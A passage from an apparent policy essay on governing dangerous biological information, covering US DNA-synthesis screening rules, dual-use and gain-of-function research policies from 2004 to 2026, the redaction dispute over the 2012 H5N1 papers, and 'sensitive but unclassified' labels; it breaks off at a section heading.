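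The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test the screening software. Under the 2024 framework, companies could choose or build their own software and largely vouch for it themselves. Now NIST will do much of the difficult work, and a company can comply by running an approved program.

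This policy is fairly close to the yellow-flag system that the National Research Council proposed in 2010, except that violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy still relies on a list, but of sequences, whereas the select agent rules list organisms. NIST can revise the list as scientists learn what particular genes do. How well the policy covers function will depend on how broadly NIST defines a sequence of concern and how quickly it updates the list.

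Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends building on NIST's "capability-based benchmarks", which she describes as maturing. Testing what software can detect is a good way to avoid writing one method into a regulation. A company could switch from comparing sequences to predicting function once that worked better, without a change to the rule. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. That risk is probably greater with a functional standard, because the companies it would govern have much of the expertise needed to write it.

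Specialists have cautiously welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reactions that the journal *Science* collected. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but criticised some of its key wording as vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

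The largest gap in the policy is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A better definition of a dangerous sequence adds little protection if customers can go to a supplier that never applies it. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would move in that direction.

### Certainty or coverage

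A list of names is easy to follow. A laboratory manager can check it in a few minutes, and small laboratories don't need a specialist to tell them what the law covers. A court can also decide whether a defendant had fair notice, which *The Progressive*'s lawyers disputed in the case of the Atomic Energy Act. Because people can go to prison for breaking the rule, these advantages probably justify keeping the select agent list even though it misses some dangers.

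A definition by function covers more than a list, but somebody has to decide what each sequence does. If every company decides for itself, careful ones will pay for experts and delay orders, while others may interpret the same words to suit themselves. Even companies acting in good faith could reach opposite conclusions. Having NIST decide for everyone should reduce this problem, but a complete and well-explained list of dangerous sequences might help somebody do harm. NIST may therefore face the same difficulty as nuclear officials, whose most precise guides are often secret.

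The choice between an agent list and a functional definition should depend partly on what happens after a match. If a match only leads to a phone call, a false alarm takes up a little of a customer's time, so officials can include uncertain cases. If it leads to prosecution, they need much stronger evidence and should stay closer to named agents. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes the July 2026 policy on research funding as a shift from lists to risk. Under that policy, uncertain cases go through a review before officials decide whether to fund them.

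A forget set built from the names on the select agent list would have the same errors as any keyword filter. The model would lose ordinary medical knowledge, such as how doctors treat anthrax, but keep a dangerous method described for an unlisted virus. Selecting documents by what they help a reader do would avoid much of this, but reviewers would disagree about many documents. Names could still be used to flag documents for a specialist to review, like the nuclear keyword list. Documents about unlisted organisms would have to be flagged for some other reason, such as describing an experiment that could make a microbe more harmful.

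## Experiments of concern: control by expected outcome

A laboratory can lawfully hold a dangerous microbe and then do an experiment that makes it more dangerous. The select agent rules mostly govern who may have an organism, so American officials built a separate system for research, in which reviewers try to predict what an experiment will produce. If the expected result is on a list of worrying outcomes, the project gets extra scrutiny or, under a July 2026 policy, no federal money. Predicting results is difficult because researchers do experiments to find out what they don't already know.

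### From seven experiments to a funding ban

The approach dates from *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council report usually called the Fink Report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the later American policies back to it. Fink's committee wanted scientists to get a review before doing any of seven kinds of experiment. Its list, which named no organisms, covered experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon.

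In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity proposed a general definition of dual use research of concern (DURC). It covered research that could be "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The definition moved attention from the microbe to the results, because someone who has never visited the laboratory can misuse a published method.

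The Fink Report and the board's definition were only advice. The first policy to impose requirements came in March 2012, during a dispute over two influenza papers. It was much narrower, covering a project only if it used one of fifteen named agents and toxins, fell into one of seven types of experiment and met the definition of DURC. Federal agencies had to look for such projects among their own grants, and a 2014 policy required research institutions to look for them too. The list did not include the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, but in October 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments on them and on influenza. A 2017 framework set the terms on which agencies could resume that funding.

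| Version | Organisms covered | What brings a project in | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink Report, 2004 | Any microbe | One of seven kinds of experiment | Proposed a review, without legal force |
| Advisory board's definition, 2007 | Any | Results that others could directly misapply | Replaced examples with a general definition |
| Policy of 2012 | Fifteen agents and toxins | Seven kinds of experiment, plus the definition of DURC | Federal agencies had to review their grants |
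| Policy of 2014 | The same fifteen | The same | Research institutions had to review projects too |
| Framework of 2017 | Pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | An expectation that the work will create, transfer or use an enhanced version | Added a review by the funding department |
| Policy of May 2024 | A much longer list, plus any potential pandemic pathogen | Nine outcomes for listed agents and four for pandemic pathogens, plus a risk assessment | Merged the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules |
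| Policy of July 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven outcomes, plus possible "significant negative societal consequences" | Barred federal funding |

The outcomes have changed little in twenty years. Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes in the latest policy were already in the Fink Report. The seven follow the 2012 list even more closely. Officials mainly changed which organisms the rules covered, who made the decision, and what happened to a project that matched one of the outcomes.

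### The 2024 and 2026 policies side by side

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) divided research into two categories. A project fell into Category 1 only if it used a listed agent, experts expected it to have one of nine outcomes, and somebody could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. Category 2 covered work expected to produce or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and had no list of organisms. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but a presidential order set it aside the day before.

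The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took its place.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Select agents, the most dangerous human pathogens and most of those one level below; separately, potential pandemic pathogens | Anything biological that can cause disease, spoil food or materials, or damage natural resources |
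| Outcomes | Nine for listed agents, four for pandemic pathogens | Seven |
| Likelihood | "Reasonably anticipated" | The research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" the outcome |
| Harm | A significant threat, from misuse of the results or from an enhanced pathogen | "Significant negative societal consequences", from any cause |
| Result of a match | Funding only if the benefits justify the risks | No federal funding |
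| Purely computational work | Voluntary oversight | Outside the ban, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part |

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are:

1. enhancing the harmful consequences of an agent;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of immunisation;
3. conferring resistance to useful treatments or preventives, or helping the agent evade detection;
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it;
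5. altering which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

A project that meets the full definition is "dangerous gain-of-function research" and cannot get federal money. A project that only "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes, and could have the same serious consequences, is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The government may fund it only after a single review body for all federal agencies has confirmed that it doesn't meet the full definition.

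Under a footnote to the definition, reviewers must weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible harm. A sufficiently useful project might fall outside the definition and avoid the ban. Under the 2024 policy, reviewers first decided whether a project was dangerous and then whether its benefits justified the danger. I think that was clearer, because reviewers didn't have to call a risky project safe in order to fund it.

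The 2026 policy requires researchers with a potentially dangerous project to write a risk mitigation plan before it can proceed. But under the policy's definition, such a plan is "not a plan on how to allow for" this kind of research. The drafters presumably meant that researchers should redesign the experiment until it is no longer dangerous, but the wording seems to rule out the projects that require a plan.

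Both policies also restrict research by location. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) states that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to refuse funding for Category 1 and Category 2 research in China, Russia and five other countries. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for all life sciences research in a "country of concern", so it would exclude a harmless study of moss as well as a dangerous study of influenza.

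### A surveillance study under both policies

Suppose a hospital with federal funding collects a common bacterium from its patients, sequences the bacterium's DNA and tests which antibiotics still kill it. The bacterium isn't on any list, and laboratories handle it with ordinary precautions.

Under the 2024 policy, the hospital would look up the bacterium, find that it was not listed and rule out Category 1. It would then have to judge whether the bacterium could spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease in a human population. This is easy to judge for a common hospital bacterium. The policy also states that surveillance typically falls outside Category 2 if nobody modifies the pathogen to make it more transmissible or harmful. The assessment might take a few minutes.

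Under the 2026 policy, the bacterium counts as a biological agent because it causes disease, so the hospital has to consider the listed outcomes. The study detects resistance but does not confer it, and most reviewers would probably end the review there. A cautious reviewer might continue, reasoning that the study "could potentially" result in a listed outcome because testing bacteria against antibiotics can favour the resistant ones. The reviewer would then have to decide whether this could seriously harm society. It almost certainly couldn't, since resistant strains are already circulating among the patients.

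The hospital should be free to do the study under either policy. But the 2026 policy has no exclusion for surveillance, so the hospital must use judgement where it could previously rely on a list. The lead scientist must also confirm the conclusion in writing. The federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous, and a deliberately false one can cost up to five years of federal funding. Failing to recognise an unexpected dangerous result can bring the same penalty. These rules give scientists good reason to report doubtful projects, but also to avoid harmless ones that would be tedious to explain.

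### How likely is likely enough?

The 2024 policy's "reasonably anticipated" and the 2026 policy's "has the potential" have almost identical definitions. Both mean that experts in the field "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". The experts don't have to be confident, but an outcome that is "technically possible, but highly unlikely" does not count.

In ordinary English the two phrases mean very different things. Nearly every experiment has the potential to produce a surprising result, but few people would say that they reasonably anticipate one. A scientist who doesn't read the definitions will probably apply the newer phrase too strictly.

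The definition would help more if the U.S. Government's 2026 policy used the phrase in its main tests. The funding ban depends on "substantial risk" and the doubtful category on "could potentially result", and the policy defines neither. The defined phrase does appear in an instruction to halt any project that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Read literally, this instruction requires scientists to stop work that only might qualify as potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

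Even where the definition applies, it sets no numerical threshold, and the answer can depend on how much research the experts consider at once. Suppose a baker who wants to copy the Harbour biscuit tests 40 waxes, each with an independent 2% chance of keeping a biscuit crisp for ten years. An expert would probably call success highly unlikely in any single test, but the chance that at least one of the 40 works is about 55%. A reviewer would therefore stop the project if they judged it as a whole, but pass all 40 tests if they judged each one separately.

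The definition also applies the same standard of likelihood to every outcome. A sensible reviewer would worry much more about a 1% chance of creating a pandemic virus than about a 1% chance of making a crop fungus slightly hardier. The 2026 policy has a separate test of harm, but it doesn't lower the standard of likelihood when the harm would be greater.

That test of harm contains another undefined term, "an information hazard", which usually means a risk that arises from spreading true information. The policy says serious consequences can include such a hazard, alongside concrete examples such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. On a broad reading, almost any paper that could teach a malicious reader something would qualify, including the hospital's report on which drugs no longer work. The 2024 definition of DURC is also vague, but it at least requires that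 someone could use the results, with little change, to pose a significant threat.

### Evidence from reviewers

By early 2023, the HHS committee responsible for the top level of review under the 2017 framework had reportedly examined only three projects. Scientists may have proposed very little work of this kind, or the people who were supposed to refer projects may have missed them or interpreted the rule narrowly. To tell which, somebody would have to re-examine a sample of the projects that never reached the committee.

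In January 2023, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported that HHS had no standard to help its funding agencies decide what was "reasonably anticipated". Agencies could therefore apply the phrase differently, and some cases may have been missed. The office also wanted HHS to tell the public more about how its reviews worked. On paper, the 2024 policy addressed both points by defining the phrase and telling agencies to publish the kinds of expertise on their review committees.

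The people who would have applied the 2024 policy still found it confusing. Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, and analysed more than 200,000 words of transcripts from 16 small-group discussions and two large ones. Participants supported the policy's aims but complained of repetitive writing, unclear terms and missing instructions. One said that two institutions could read the same rules and apply them differently. Several asked for real cases that explained what had worried officials, and one suggested borrowing the levels of confidence that intelligence analysts attach to their judgements.

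The workshop is good evidence that experienced staff found the text hard to use, but not that they would have made bad decisions with it. The organisers invited participants through professional networks, and the policy had not yet taken effect. Some of the confusion may have come from careless reading. One participant feared having to review every routine experiment on *E. coli* that might change its host range, although ordinary *E. coli* was not on the Category 1 list. That fear fits the 2026 policy much better, which covers any biological agent that can cause disease.

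Clearer wording might not be enough. Gillum and colleagues cite research by Basbug and others, who found that high-status lead scientists often resist safety requirements. American policy relies on lead scientists to assess their own projects first, so the people with the most to lose from a review decide whether to ask for one. The 2026 policy tries to counter this with audits, and also requires funding agencies to check proposals themselves.

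### The case for and against dropping the lists

Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, strongly supports the change. He argues that no set of lists can cover everything biology might produce, so case-by-case review of the grey areas is better. History supports him, because the 2012 policy missed SARS and MERS and officials had to add another set of rules. A list can also give false reassurance. One participant in the Reno workshop feared that people would treat anything not on the list as "automatically okay".

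The government's case for the policy concerns who decides as well as what the rules cover. In *White House Releases New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences* (2026), NIH promises "independent, top-down assessments" of projects that might make biological agents more harmful. A single review body could build consistent precedents more easily than hundreds of separate university committees. But it will see only the projects referred to it and the sample it audits.

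Critics object mainly to the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague text will complicate the rules. The law firm Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* advises institutions to expect to evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research. Most of that work will be harmless, and reviewing it will leave committees less time for the few projects that need careful study.

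RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria for the new definition, which human experts and AI systems could both use in reviews. This would make decisions more consistent, but detailed criteria would share some of the weaknesses of a list, since a scientist could design a project that stayed just outside them.

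I think the critics are right about the wording and the supporters are right about coverage. The 2024 policy handled this fairly well because it used a list for most agents and an open definition for the pathogens that could do the most harm. Agencies could make the 2026 policy easier to apply by listing work they presume to be safe, such as ordinary surveillance of common bacteria. Nuclear officials did something similar in 1948 with their guide to unclassified fields. Scientists whose projects were on that list could proceed quickly, and a microbe would no longer escape review merely because it was missing from a list of dangerous agents.

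### Waiting for guidance

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create review committees and train their researchers. The policy is inconsistent on two of these points. Its opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but a later section gives them 120, the figure NIH uses. One passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose work could be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life sciences funding.

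It is unclear whether agencies met the October and November deadlines. Jones Day's 17 November newsletter (2026) summarises the policy and mentions neither a review body nor agency guidance, but a short summary could easily have left them out.

Any delay keeps some scientists from working. In June 2025 NIH began suspending or terminating projects under an interim definition. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page quotes the core of that definition, which covers research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept the flagged projects paused until both the review body and the guidance existed. Early in September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused. Some of these projects may be allowed under the new definition, but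 their researchers will have lost more than a year.

### Designs on a computer

The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent. The 2024 policy went slightly further. It encouraged but did not require institutions to review computer models that could directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

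There are good reasons for this exemption, since a design on a screen cannot infect anyone and most biological software has ordinary medical and scientific uses. But the exemption fits badly with the reference to information hazards. If publishing a laboratory result can harm society through what readers learn, so could publishing a working design. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence, so officials may revisit the exemption.

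A developer could use the policy's list of outcomes to choose documents for a forget set, but would need to distinguish causing an outcome from observing it. The policy restricts research that confers drug resistance, while the hospital in the example only observes it. A filter that ignored this difference would leave the model unable to help a doctor choose an antibiotic. Some documents would still be hard to sort, because a paper on how resistance arises in patients may also contain enough detail for a reader to produce it deliberately.

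## Redaction: publishing results without methods

By the time a journal receives a paper with a dangerous result, the experiment is over, and the only decision left is how much to print. One option is redaction, which means publishing the finding without the details someone would need to repeat the work. Redaction therefore separates dangerous knowledge from general knowledge within a single paper.

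A redacted paper on the Harbour biscuit would report that a plant wax kept biscuits crisp for ten years, but leave out the name of the wax and the baking temperature. Readers would learn that such a biscuit is possible, but a rival would still have to find the wax. Classification guides distinguish between topics similarly, but officials can enforce a guide on people who work for them. A journal can redact a paper only if the editor and authors agree. Redaction also removes details that other scientists would normally use to check the result.

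### The H5N1 papers

By February 2013 H5N1 bird flu had killed 364 of the 615 people known to have caught it, although doctors had probably missed many mild cases. It rarely passes between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had independently reached a similar result. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* reports that NIH did not recognise that the results were dual-use until Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* in the United States and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature* in Britain.

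The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board could only advise and had no legal authority over publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended redaction. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) says the board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the "methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people who meant harm. It also wanted the authors to explain the benefits of the research and their safety precautions.

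The board treated the finding and the details differently because they were useful to different people. Health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain until then, but most of them did not need instructions for making such a virus.

But some scientists needed the details, including those who monitored wild viruses for worrying changes, so the government promised to set up secure access for people with a legitimate need. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, said it was essential for public health that influenza researchers could get the full details, as CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports. Both journals would consider redaction only if such a scheme existed.

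### Why nobody built the sharing scheme

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a small group of public health and influenza experts, who recommended publishing both papers in full. They also discussed the sharing scheme and found that international agreements and national laws would complicate it. Under one agreement, countries that supply influenza samples expect to share in the benefits of research on them. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of these countries might have seen restricted access to the results as a breach and become less willing to send samples.

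American export law was another obstacle. Work that went through a government security review before publication would have lost the exemption for fundamental research, so sending the withheld details to an approved scientist abroad might have needed a licence.

Somebody would also have had to decide who counted as a legitimate recipient. A short list would have made a leak less likely but also made the scheme less useful, because tracking a virus across Asia and Africa takes many laboratories and health ministries.

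The board asked about the scheme when it met again in March 2012, and officials said they were still exploring options. Eight months later, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) still described a "binary" choice in which either scientists published openly or the government severely restricted the information, for example by classifying it.

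### The reversal of March 2012

At the March meeting the board read revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records why the members disagreed.

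| Question | The majority of 12 | The minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Would Fouchier's paper help somebody do harm soon? | No, because the virus did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it seemed to spread and to be as harmful as the natural virus |
| Would the data help public health? | Perhaps, by improving surveillance and preparation for a pandemic | Probably not soon, and they might distract from more important changes in wild viruses |
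| Would secrecy damage international cooperation? | Yes, and that could weaken preparation for a pandemic | Cooperation was essential, but did not justify publishing this paper |

The main disagreement was about what the virus could do. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets which caught it through the air did not die, and the majority found this reassuring. But the majority still thought some information should be left out of the paper, and it warned the authors not to add anything that would enable somebody to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne.

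It is hard to tell how much the lack of a controlled-access scheme influenced the vote. The board gave reasons concerning risk, benefit and cooperation, but didn't say how much weight each carried. Without a scheme, though, redaction would have kept the details from the scientists the board most wanted to help, which made full publication look better than it had in December. Members on both sides of the vote still urged the government to create controlled access for future papers.

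In April the NIH director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the advice, as *The Scientist* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The editors of *Nature*, who had commissioned their own assessment of the risks, decided not to consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future.

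### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials had wanted to stop the paper but had no law that let them do so directly, and a presentation hosted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, describes an export licence as "the only instrument available". European export rules covered highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them. Sending the manuscript to *Science* would take that technology out of the European Union, so the government required a licence. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) gives the maximum penalty for exporting without one as six years in prison or a €78,000 fine.

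Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April 2012. His employer then went to court, arguing that he had not needed one because the European rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that exemptions from a rule against the spread of weapons should be narrow. Fouchier had gone beyond published methods by identifying which genetic changes mattered, and the court took the journal *Science*'s interest as a sign that the work was new. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court also called making the virus airborne "a practical goal" and said that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic.

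This reasoning leaves very little of either exemption. A leading journal normally publishes only new results, so almost any paper it accepts would fail the test for public information. And if producing a particular result counts as a practical goal, most experiments have one. Fouchier estimated that hundreds of papers a year would need licences. He also noted that H7N9, a different bird flu virus that had recently killed people in China, was not on the list, so the ruling did not apply to his work on it.

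In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside without deciding whether the work was basic research. It held that Fouchier had no grounds for complaint because he had obtained his licence, and that the lower court should not have heard the case. The government considered its approach vindicated. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) reports the view of Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist who had followed the dispute, that the court had avoided the substance of the case. He thought scientists still had to ask for a licence, and that anyone who objected should sue before applying. He added that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, although foreigners could read it within minutes.

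The government kept to its position. During the 2015–16 session, it answered the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, by pointing to the export-control duties that researchers have before they publish. It thought a biological attack was unlikely, partly because an effective weapon is hard to make, but it feared the possible consequences.

A licence was a poor tool for redaction, because the minister could only allow the whole paper or block it. Enemark proposes a third option, a permit for "targeted export". The scientist would name the recipients to the government, which would authorise and pay for sending them the full findings. This would keep the details available to people who could use them, but a scientist would gain much less from it than from a paper in *Science*, and might not apply for the permit.

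### The dispute over withholding

Supporters of full publication argued mainly that it would protect health. Fouchier said that knowing what to look for would let officials detect a dangerous virus early and try to eradicate it, or at least test vaccines and drugs before a pandemic began. Paul Keim, who chaired the board, was "not confident at all" that surveillance could spot such a virus in time, and thought existing vaccines and drugs were inadequate. His doubts seem justified for 2012, but surveillance can improve, and a paper remains useful for decades.

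Withholding methods also makes research harder to check. If other laboratories cannot repeat an experiment, a mistake in it may go unnoticed for years and influence spending on vaccines. But if the methods are published, a laboratory with weaker precautions might repeat the work and let the virus escape. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that the board considered this risk in 2011 but gave it less weight than deliberate misuse.

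Fouchier and two colleagues also argued that redaction would achieve little, since the methods for making similar viruses were already published. Enemark replies that a paper also assembles scattered information and explains it clearly. The government made the same compilation argument in the *Progressive* case, and it is stronger here because the paper also contained new results. Fouchier's argument also weakens his own case, because if the details added nothing for an attacker, they probably added less for health officials than he claimed.

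Some evidence suggests that hostile groups read scientific journals. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a crude laboratory but never produced a weapon. The episode supports both sides of the debate over redaction, because open papers encouraged the attempt but were not enough to make it succeed.

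Redaction can also cause diplomatic trouble. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing biological weapons and asks them to share biological knowledge for peaceful purposes. If a government hides the methods of an experiment it considers dangerous, others may suspect a weapons programme. Giving the details to foreign health officials would reduce the suspicion, but that again requires a scheme for sharing them.

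### The 1918 virus, a toxin and horsepox

In September 2005 the board reviewed two papers on the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, one on its genetic sequence and the other on its reconstruction. Critics called the sequence the design of a weapon of mass destruction, but the board recommended open publication, and *Science* and *Nature* printed the papers that year. Nobody tried to withhold the sequence, so the case is no evidence of how long secrecy would have lasted. But later governments cannot reverse a decision to publish, even when the facts behind it change. The board had to judge how hard the sequence would be to use in 2005, and synthetic DNA has since become much cheaper.

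In 2013 public health scientists in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sick infant. They published the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin would work against it. Other scientists later found that an available antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public.

The botulinum case is the best example of redaction working. The secrecy ended because the reason for it had gone, which fits the NSABB's suggestion in a 2012 draft that a finding might wait until countermeasures were available. It also helped that few laboratories had the bacterium, so outsiders could not simply sequence it themselves. But withholding the sequence made the original claim harder to check, and later work identified the toxin as a hybrid of known types. Wider access might have corrected the mistake sooner and shown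 that the secrecy was unnecessary.

The third case involved horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a Canadian team's account of building the virus from synthetic DNA. The team hoped to develop a better vaccine, while critics feared that the paper would help somebody recreate smallpox. News of the experiment had come out in 2017, so the journal could have withheld only the details. The case doesn't show whether the details would have stayed secret, but it suggests that a journal is badly placed to decide what to withhold, because scientists usually talk about their work before they publish it.

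### Managed access in 2025

In October 2025 *Science* published the study, by Microsoft researchers and colleagues, in which some DNA-screening software missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers published their finding but kept the sensitive data and some of the code out of the public version, under an arrangement much like the one officials had failed to set up in 2012.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, stores the withheld material. It sorts the material into tiers by potential harm, from fairly harmless summaries to sensitive data and working software. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they may use and share the material. The arrangement also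 allows material to be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

This managed access avoids some of the problems of 2012. An independent body chooses the recipients, so other countries have less reason to see the scheme as an American restriction. The work was done on computers, without virus samples from countries that expected something in return. The main users are companies and researchers who work on DNA screening, a much smaller group than the people who monitor influenza.

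No one has yet shown that the arrangement can keep data secret for long. An approved user could leak the data, and a non-profit can do little except refuse further access and perhaps sue. The withheld material also doesn't count as published under American export rules, so sending some of it abroad might require an export license. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, posted the same month, likewise allows high-risk projects to continue with limits on publishing their methods or data, but neither arrangement binds scientists who prefer to publish everything.

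### When the finding is enough

Redaction protects most when experts already think a result is possible and the missing detail is hard to find. It works badly when a rival mainly lacks confidence that something can be done, because the finding is still published. For example, if bakers have long believed that no coating could keep a biscuit crisp for ten years, learning that a wax can do it may help them more than learning which wax. The name of the wax would help more if they already expected success and had hundreds of waxes to test.

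The botulinum sequence met that description fairly well. Scientists already knew of several types of botulinum toxin, so another was no great surprise, and nobody could work out its sequence from the announcement. The 2025 paper did reveal that the screening software could be evaded, but by the time it appeared, the developers had prepared updates and repaired much of the weakness.

H5N1 was a much harder case. Specialists had not known whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, and the board described the techniques in both papers as well known. Health officials most needed to know that the virus could adapt, but anyone with the right skills could infer from the same news that it was worth trying to do the same. Redaction could have slowed such a person down by hiding which genetic changes mattered, but it could not have hidden the success, which Fouchier had announced in Malta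 three months before the board made its recommendation.

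## Sensitive but unclassified: withdrawing information already public

Governments sometimes try to take back information they have already released. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies removed maps, technical reports and reactor documents from their websites. Most of this material was not classified, but officials thought it unwise to keep publishing it. They called such information "sensitive but unclassified".

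Officials have practical reasons to want a category between secret and open. Anyone who uses a classified document needs a clearance, which rules out most people who might need, say, a power station's floor plan during a fire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls*, the State Department adopted the label in 1995 to keep classified material to a minimum and to share sensitive information with embassy staff who needed it.

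The label has little legal force outside the agency that applies it. Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone may request a federal record, and an agency can refuse only under one of nine exemptions, covering, for example, classified information, trade secrets and personnel files. Knezo (2006), in *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls*, points out that calling information sensitive does not make it exempt. Taking a document off a website is much easier than refusing a request, because often no law required the agency to post it.

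### Labels without a definition

In 1981 Congress added a section to the Atomic Energy Act that created one of the earliest of these categories, unclassified controlled nuclear information, which covers subjects such as security measures at nuclear sites. PolicyRisk's *DOE Nuclear Information Protection* (2026) summarises the current rules. Before applying the label, an official must find that release could reasonably be expected to have a "significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on national defence. The official cannot apply it to information in the public domain, or use it to hide embarrassment or a violation of the law. The public-domain exclusion would have ruled out the label for most of the information that agencies withdrew twenty years later.

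Later labels were much vaguer. A 1984 presidential directive ordered agencies to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security, but did not define the term. A witness from Congress's auditing agency warned that the term could cover records on hazardous materials, flight safety and monetary policy. In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, extended protection to information that could harm "other government interests", including economic, industrial and agricultural ones. Critics objected that the policy was too broad and gave intelligence agencies influence over civilian information, and the administration withdrew it in 1987.

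Congress then wrote its own definition of "sensitive" in the Computer Security Act of 1987. It was also broad, covering any information whose loss or misuse could adversely affect "the conduct of Federal programs". But the Act stated that it gave agencies no authority to refuse requests for records.

Agencies kept using broad definitions. By 1997, under Navy guidance, "all business conducted within the federal government is sensitive but unclassified", which gave staff no help in deciding what to protect. That same year, a commission on government secrecy counted at least 52 different markings on unclassified information. In 2004, the Congressional Research Service found that the Department of Energy used the same wording as Poindexter's withdrawn policy.

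### The withdrawals after September 2001

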